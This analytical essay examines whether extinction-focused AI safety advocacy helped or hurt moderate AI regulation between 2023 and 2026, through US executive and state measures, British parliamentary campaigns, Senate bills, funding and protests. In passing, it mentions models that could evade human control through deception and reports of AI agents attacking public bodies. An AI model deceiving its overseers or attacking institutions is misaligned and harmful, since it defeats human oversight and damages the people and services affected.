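In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A few days later Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from the leading labs to test models. Both were moderate goals, and Transformer credits them to the "inside game" of advocates who worked within governments and companies.

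The order's definition of a risky model includes one that could evade human control through deception, so people who worried about losing control of AI probably had some influence on the text. The order doesn't mention a halt. Bruce Reed, then the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, but no official appears to have credited Yudkowsky with adding to Biden's concern.

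In Britain, Sunak had shared the Center for AI Safety's statement, and his government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Two months earlier, Hogarth had called in the Financial Times for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". His public alarm did not disqualify him, but he had not asked for a permanent worldwide stop.

There is therefore almost no evidence that maximalists helped to win either measure. There is better evidence that they did no serious harm. People in the White House press room laughed at "literally everyone on Earth will die" in March 2023, but the administration still issued its order seven months later. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. His party's platform had criticized the order for holding back innovation and imposing left-wing ideas, and did not mention doomsayers.

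### Two California bills and a Senate vote

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state needed safeguards but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

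Earlier that month Newsom had told a technology conference that he had to weigh AI's demonstrable risks against its hypothetical ones. This remark is the closest thing to evidence that talk of extinction hurt the bill. But the same objection applies to anyone who warns of a future catastrophe, whatever probability they give it, so the bill's sponsors could not have avoided it by disowning Yudkowsky. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which is enough to explain a veto even if maximalist rhetoric had no effect.

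A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote it using a report from a group of experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. The legislature passed the bill three days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so the book cannot have helped it pass. SB 53 looked modest beside SB 1047, so the moderates' own earlier bill, rather than the call for a worldwide halt, in effect served as their radical flank.

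The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws was the moderates' most lopsided victory. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed removing the provision, talked about protecting children, artists and conservatives from technology companies. Republican governors and state attorneys general did not want Congress to override their laws. There is little sign that fear of superintelligence decided the votes. The maximalists also seem unlikely to have done the cause much damage, since it won 99 votes.

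### ControlAI and the British government

ControlAI provides much better evidence, because it told politicians directly about extinction and counted who signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about three staff began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. They held more than 160 meetings, and just under half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed afterwards. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office. The assessment was written by members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and it discloses this conflict of interest.

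They compared ControlAI with other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The comparison looks less flattering without the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures:

| Campaign | Aim | Supporters at Westminster | Time | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 5.8 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
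| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |

Only about half of ControlAI's 93 were MPs, so the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a cause many Conservatives already supported, while hardly any legislators anywhere had signed a warning about extinction from AI before ControlAI started. ControlAI's result is still impressive for a small group.

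The statement they signed was much less radical than the briefings might suggest. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives its full text. The signatories repeat the 2023 appeal to make the risk of extinction a global priority, warn that superintelligence would compromise national security, and ask the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation". They give no odds of extinction and don't ask for a halt. The campaign is good evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction and then endorse a moderate policy, but not that they would have accepted claims of near-certain doom.

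ControlAI asked for more in September 2026. Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

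The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train such models. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who copies protected work usually risks a lawsuit rather than a prohibition. Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Still, although he wanted to avoid a ban, he said Britain already had one when he could have called the idea absurd.

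Within weeks the government was seeking moderate powers of its own. In mid-October it proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refused. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause gave the government very broad discretion and that Parliament would have little time to examine it. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and proposed international principles on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse.

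A government that rejects a ban and then offers testing and a G20 agreement is doing roughly what the theory of a positive radical flank effect predicts. There is also some documentary evidence that campaigners influenced these offers. ControlAI had helped to draft an amendment to the same cyber bill in March, and the September letter had asked for action through the same G20 presidency. But the March amendment covered emergency shutdowns of data centres and AI systems, not company inspections, and the G20 was an obvious venue for anyone who wanted an international agreement on AI.

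The government had other reasons to act. Breese linked the pressure on ministers to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to reports of AI agents attacking public bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Prime Minister Burnham spoke after a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that he believed had used AI, and two days after talking to Amodei and Hassabis (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). The AI Security Institute, created through the inside game of 2023, had also written to him in 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

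Coxon cannot be the whole explanation, since Sobel introduced his bill on the day Coxon resigned and must have prepared it earlier. ControlAI probably helped make superintelligence a subject British politicians could discuss without embarrassment, but there is only suggestive evidence that it produced the government's own measures. The papers civil servants wrote on the October clause would show whether they were responding to ControlAI's supporters or to the cyberattacks.

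### A donor and a senator

The best-known account of harm comes from William MacAskill. In his 2025 exchange with Bensinger, he recalled trying the previous year to persuade someone to start funding AI safety. This person took AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation was "a total misfire", MacAskill wrote, because the potential donor equated AI safety with stopping AI development. The donor thought that would never happen and was annoyed to hear an idea they considered dumb. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor.

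If he was right, the article may have cost the field many times more money than PauseAI has ever spent. But the part about TIME is a guess, and the donor has not spoken publicly. The six-month letter, or the name PauseAI, could have given the same impression. Someone who cares about AI takeover but wants an excuse not to give away a fortune may also seize on the least practical proposal. The story is decent evidence that the confusion exists among people who matter, though it only weakly indicates the source.

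The meeting's failure is also awkward for supporters of distancing, because MacAskill is not a maximalist and was there in person, where he could explain that most safety work has nothing to do with a halt. Perhaps the donor had decided long before. If so, moderates would have had to distinguish themselves from maximalists in 2023, when hardly any did so formally.

On the other side, Yudkowsky gained the attention of Senator Bernie Sanders, who posted a video on 4 March 2026 that included him among the "leading AI experts" Sanders had gone to Silicon Valley to consult. Three weeks later Sanders introduced his bill for a moratorium on new data centres and told reporters that AI could affect "our very survival as human beings on this planet".

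The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate, the company chiefs' own warnings, the pause letter and the Future of Life Institute's later call for a prohibition, but it doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Sanders may have left Yudkowsky out because the others were more respectable, or because he found them more persuasive. Either way, when his staff had to justify the bill to other legislators, they relied on people who give lower odds than Yudkowsky does.

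They also cited Demis Hassabis, who said "I think so" when a journalist asked him at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused. Four months earlier, Michael Trazzi and another hunger striker had sat outside his company's offices to demand almost exactly that commitment. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Trazzi counts the answer as a success. The strike may have contributed to the case for a Senate bill, but nobody has shown that the journalist asked because of it.

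By September Sanders had moved closer to MIRI's position. With Representative Greg Casar, he proposed to ban superintelligence permanently, to pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. He announced the bill after the break-in at Hugging Face but five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon did not cause this shift either. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that he invited Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in, to brief other senators.

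There is direct evidence that Yudkowsky reached Sanders, and he plausibly influenced Sanders's proposed ban. But a ban is what maximalists want. It would help moderates only if it made smaller measures easier to pass, and there is little evidence of that. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules.

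One hopeful sign came in August, when Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's pause. None embraced it, but almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, the partial exception, answered, "A pause is fine — but then what?" (Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026)). Leicht had expected politicians to attack the pause to prove that they liked technology, as two Democratic senators had done in March, but by August the likely candidates seemed to think it safer to say nothing. Their silence leaves room for a moderate proposal, though it doesn't show that they would support one.

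Sanders's warnings put off some people on his own side. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Sharing the AI safety movement's alarm did not make Sanders its ally at elections either. In a North Carolina primary in March, he endorsed one candidate while a political committee led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed her opponent, who narrowly won.

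### The accord and the leaked bill

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Safety advocates had long asked for outside checks, but voluntary ones are much weaker than the law most of them wanted.

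The accord came six days after Sanders published his bill and less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. The maximalists may have helped, since companies that fear a ban have a reason to accept auditors, but the evidence for this radical flank effect is little more than the timing. No public document shows that the White House or the companies signed because of the threat of a ban. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators himself, and Trump had little reason to fear a bill that his own party could block.

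In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating as its proposal to Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web.

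In this case, criticism got a company to make a promise within days. But the critics were asking for stronger versions of ordinary regulation, and a moderate with no ties to MIRI could have made the same complaints. The episode shows that tough criticism of a company can work, but it doesn't show that predicting certain doom is effective.

### Did distancing satisfy hostile critics?

Opponents of regulation have used Yudkowsky's airstrike passage for years. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later fought SB 1047, cited calls for strikes on data centres as an example of where fear of AI leads. Garry Tan made a similar argument after the attack on Altman's home. The passage lets them argue about bombing instead of testing. It is unclear whether it changed any legislator's vote, and nothing in the veto of SB 1047 suggests that it did.

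In October 2026, SE Gyges published *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, which reproduced the part of the TIME article about nuclear war and told readers that Yudkowsky's circle should not make policy. The gossip in the title has no bearing on whether a testing law is a good idea. But Gyges also makes the political charge that the rest of the field serves as a "smokescreen" for Yudkowsky's circle and its beliefs. As evidence, Gyges points out that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor, and that Altman has credited him with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence.

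These facts show that Yudkowsky influenced many people, not that they agree with him. DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build what he wants to prohibit. The essay is worrying for moderates because it begins with the "great effort over many years" to separate AI safety from its origins and presents that effort as a way of hiding them. A reader who accepts this will take a moderate's next disclaimer as further proof of hiding.

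The timing of the wider backlash also suggests that distance from maximalist rhetoric gives little protection. All nine lines of attack that Johnston tracked spiked after Coxon resigned, though neither Coxon nor Amodei, whose essay followed, was asking for a worldwide halt. METR, which has never campaigned for a halt, also became a target, and Johnston thinks this was because Amodei had proposed giving such evaluators more access. If Johnston is right, opponents would have attacked METR however much it distanced itself from MIRI, because a moderate policy depended on it.

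The industry-linked accounts that Johnston identified included those of Leading the Future, a similar group called Innovation Council Action and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The White House shared a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Moderates are unlikely to win over such opponents by criticising Yudkowsky, because the opponents dislike regulation itself.

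But Johnston also found commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as company hype. Because he searched for accounts that were spreading these claims, he can identify the loudest ones but can't tell how many people believed the claims. The many people who posted the same thing in the same week also may not have coordinated.

The White House signed its accord four days after Johnston published. Even an administration that was taking part in the backlash adopted a moderate measure, though the backlash may have helped keep the measure voluntary.

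Moderates might hope to win over critics like Faine Greenwood. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) wants regulators to treat AI as they treated drones, through a long, dull process run by experienced safety engineers. Greenwood imagines that governments had instead paid young enthusiasts to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people, while real drones kept hitting passenger jets. The essay links to the TIME article as one example of the enthusiasts' strangeness.

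Much of what Greenwood asks for is compatible with the moderate programme. But the complaint applies to anyone who puts a hypothetical catastrophe ahead of scams, lost jobs and violence, and who goes to the same parties as the people they are supposed to check. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% instead of 99% is still worrying about the hypothetical. Moderates would answer Greenwood better by working on present harms and bringing in outside experts than by writing another article about why Yudkowsky is wrong.

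## What the distancing cost the coalition

Distancing seldom satisfied hostile critics, and people who worry about AI may have lost some money, signatures and marchers because of it. Those losses are fairly easy to count, but their causes are hard to establish. Someone who thinks a pause would do harm would refuse to support PauseAI even if no moderate had ever criticised it. Distancing is to blame only when people who want much the same thing as PauseAI hold back because of how supporting it would look, or because a quarrel has driven them away.

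### Money

In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI would run out of money in October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep operating, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to add paid campaigns and lobbyists in several countries. The $300,000 is less than 2% of the $17 million that the Future of Life Institute spent in 2024.

No large funder appears to have said publicly why it turned PauseAI down. A foundation might fear being associated with the group, doubt that protests work or prefer another applicant, and its silence doesn't show which.

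Individual donors who commented on the appeal were more open. One thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but hadn't given because the group doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build the leading models. The donor guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to go through if American rather than Australian politicians pushed for it. An Australian volunteer replied that countries such as Indonesia and Singapore could propose terms that neither the United States nor China would see as surrender. The donor's objection is about strategy, but the split between the two PauseAI organisations makes it harder to answer, because PauseAI US runs the American campaign.

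Another commenter refused to give PauseAI US any money while Holly Elmore was associated with it. He complained that she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended, and had likened him to a supporter of slavery. He also wouldn't give to PauseAI while it kept the same name and said so little about how closely the two groups had once been linked. He still told some people that PauseAI US was a sensible choice given their values. A third commenter liked many of Elmore's posts and considered donating, partly because Anthropic's employees were unlikely to give her group much money. Nobody has counted how many donors her manner repelled or attracted.

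### Wanting a pause without wanting PauseAI

A computer science student once told AI safety researchers that either everyone who wants to slow AI down should publicly support PauseAI, or a pause is much more popular than PauseAI and someone should close that gap. The student asked why neither was happening.

Some of the answers raised policy objections that would keep people away from PauseAI whatever its reputation. One critic pointed to proposals on PauseAI's website that would have required developers to get approval to train models above a certain size. The example given was a billion parameters, and the critic could have trained a model that big personally. Another proposal restricted any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although plenty of models already did so without causing harm. A defender thought the website was probably out of date. Another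 reader feared that a pause would push research into secret military programmes, where safety researchers could do much less.

Other answers were about appearances. One supporter of PauseAI US admitted feeling silly defending it in public, because writing long policy reports seems high-status and protesting seems low-status. Another reader expected that if advocates requested a pause, opponents would quote that request when the advocates later asked for something modest.

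Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* gives some support to the second worry. He declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He says opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, claiming they must have wanted a pause. But most of the people mocked did not want one, so staying away from PauseAI would not have protected them.

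A researcher at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, was puzzled that PauseAI had attracted far fewer signatures than the Future of Life Institute for a similar statement, even though CeSIA's own survey found that the French public wanted to slow down or pause. PauseAI replied that it reached fewer people because it had less money, and that people like Yoshua Bengio "deliberately keep some distance" from its advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. If PauseAI is right about Bengio's reasons, this is the clearest example of distancing that deprived it of support from someone who shares much of its alarm.

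PauseAI's reputation also suffers from another group's conduct. One reader warned that whatever either PauseAI organisation does will reflect on the other unless one changes its name. PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, but this does not solve the problem, because most people who see the name will never hear about it.

### Signatures for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton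 Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By the end of the month the statement had almost 65,000 signatures, eight from Nobel laureates.

Hinton and Bengio signed both this statement and the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed only the one on extinction risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign, and none did. Distancing does not explain these missing signatures, because the companies were building what the statement would prohibit, and Amodei still opposed stopping a year later.

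Tegmark argued that the statement usefully separated two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, while the other wants nobody to race. One commenter was glad to see the end of an alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who didn't. Another complained that Tegmark had left out people like him, who wanted global coordination but also wanted safety research in case it failed, and who didn't think a relatively responsible company should stop alone. Many moderates believe something close to this, so they don't fit into either camp.

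Some people declined to sign because of the wording. An OpenAI employee objected that superintelligence had no agreed definition, and expected a ban to drive development into secrecy. A signatory of the 2023 statement would have signed again if not for the condition about public support, because they thought popular votes were a poor way to make such decisions, citing Brexit. Tegmark replied that experts and legislators could settle the details of the definition once there was political will for a ban.

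Other people seem to have wanted to sign but held back. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. The OpenAI employee doubted that anyone there would be punished for signing, since he knew of no colleagues who had got into trouble for signing a petition supporting SB 1047. Tegmark offered to let nervous employees make their signatures conditional on five, ten or more colleagues also signing.

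The organisers of a separate statement for a ban circulated it among alignment researchers, and they report in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* that some declined to sign even though they agreed with the view it expressed. Fear of an employer can't explain these refusals, because the researchers mostly worked outside the leading companies. Campaigners should probably worry most about refusals from people who already agree with them.

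### Marches

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. In February 2026, PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, Assemble and other groups, in what it called the first coalition march of AI activists. About 300 people walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta.

The coalition increased turnout but made the message less clear. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by an attendee who went because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He is otherwise enthusiastic about AI and thought some common complaints about it, such as its water use, were dumb. Another marcher was disappointed that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction.

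The same marcher disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that people who came because of present-day harms ended the day in favour of a pause. The organising groups had agreed on the demand for a pause beforehand. At the closing assembly, people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and this marcher saw nobody change their mind. PauseAI's leaders may have seen something different, but they have not published a count of people's views before and after.

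MIRI has proposed a much larger march in Washington, calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can pledge to attend, but MIRI will hold the march only if 100,000 people sign up. When 711 had done so, the designer of the pledge form appealed for more names in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. By 31 May 2026, the counter on the book's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page had reached 1,056, about 1% of the target. In August MIRI still described the march as conditional, and no news outlet appears to have reported it taking place.

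The march may have lost some pledges because people disagreed with the maximalists. The organisers state that "we believe" superintelligence built with anything like current techniques will kill everyone. One sympathiser, who put the chance below 50%, might have marched anyway but objected that the statement seemed to speak for everybody there. Another had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, and suspected that the wording would discourage many others. The designer also thought that a protest that large would need a broader message.

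Even if the wording had put off nine people for every one who pledged, different wording would have brought the total to fewer than 11,000. MIRI had not yet campaigned hard for the march, and people had to promise to travel on a date they might learn only a month ahead. A commenter also noted in February 2026 that MIRI had little experience of running protests but did not seem to be coordinating with PauseAI, which had more, and nobody explained why.

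### Insults

Some readers worried that Yudkowsky himself was putting people off. An admirer wrote *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments* while wondering whether to donate to MIRI. The admirer had found that people's opinion of Yudkowsky affected whether they would read his book, and recalled him saying that effective altruists who began to expect AI soon only after ChatGPT appeared had the intelligence of a houseplant.

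Someone asked Yudkowsky whether people deserved credit for predicting in 2025 that AI would arrive within 30 years, and he answered that this only showed more intelligence than a potted plant. When an admirer misread this answer, Yudkowsky replied that he had said something else and suggested asking a language model to explain the difference. The admirer accepted the correction but found the suggestion insulting too.

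Yudkowsky argued in his defence that being "very polite about the house burning down" had not worked. He conceded that rudeness might not work either, but said it took less time. He was tired, had already tried to change when he was younger, and would rather stop talking than try again. He wanted other people to speak to the audiences he put off.

One critic answered that plenty of writers snap at people online, but Yudkowsky insults his allies. Effective altruists had funded MIRI for years and made up much of the AI safety field. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't regard them as good allies. Others said in his defense that his book and its supplements contain none of this abuse, and his interviews probably contain very little.

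Voters and officials are much more likely to see the book and the interviews than a remark on a forum. So the rudeness probably does most of its damage within the field, among people who might otherwise donate, recommend the book or work with MIRI. *Please be serious* said the public appearances did harm too and begged Yudkowsky to stop making them, though it expressed hope that he would keep writing.

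Campaigners also make moral accusations against people who work at AI companies. An employee of PauseAI US called it personally and morally wrong to join one, especially for someone who thinks there is a serious chance that it will destroy humanity. He included sales and design staff, since they could find jobs elsewhere. He also argued that without such criticism, people who join the companies get mostly praise on Twitter. In an older exchange, a campaigner told an OpenAI researcher that the companies' safety work was safetywashing. The researcher feared that activists would turn against useful research, as some environmentalists had turned against nuclear power.

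Alexander complained in October 2026 that some people now treated the idea of preparing for a failed pause as an "accelerationist plot". If safety staff believe campaigners see them as part of such a plot, they have little reason to share information or sign a joint letter.

The accusation deserves an answer, because a safety researcher can make models safer and still help a reckless company look responsible. But Elmore also attacked people outside the companies, and the commenter she had criticised said this made it very hard to work with PauseAI US. Yudkowsky opposed her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic, so how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is doesn't determine whether they accept personal attacks.

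### What separation preserved

Some of the separation would have happened without any quarrel, because MIRI's policy researchers work there for what they believe. Buck Shlegeris thought they would be better off at another organisation, except for the attention Yudkowsky brings them. One of their colleagues replied that many of them considered a halt the best hope and would be dissatisfied working on anything else.

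Separate groups can also do different jobs. The CeSIA researcher valued PauseAI because its French branch had publicly challenged Luc Julia, a well-known AI risk sceptic, in a way that would have been difficult for an organisation like CeSIA. Moderates such as Shlegeris limit what they say in public so that company staff will keep talking to them.

The case for distance is weaker with legislators, some of whom evidently do not fear being associated with a group called PauseAI. PauseAI held its February 2026 conference inside the European Parliament, where eight members attended and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main speech. Its German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and works closely with ControlAI.

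A narrow demand can bring people together without requiring them to agree on the odds of catastrophe. On 11 July 2026, protesters from Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. They asked the chief executive of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he joined because the demand was so precise, and that he would have stayed at home if the march had simply been against AI.

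The organiser Michael Trazzi planned to invite Soares to speak again at a later protest, alongside people from other groups. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, he quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. *You should come to the AI protest* also invited company employees, assuring them that they would be supporting a goal their employers had already endorsed in principle.

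Cooperation also spread well beyond people who worry about extinction. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* range from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on 20 October 2026, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that activists rallied there that day.

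Neither PauseAI nor MIRI was among the 18. PauseAI may have preferred it that way, since its leaders try to avoid any association with general hostility to AI. It too gives up some allies to protect its reputation.

The Center for AI Safety did not ask its signatories to endorse any policy in 2023, but in 2026 it was collecting names for a statement, promoted by YouTube stars, that calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" (Team Human, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*). The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.
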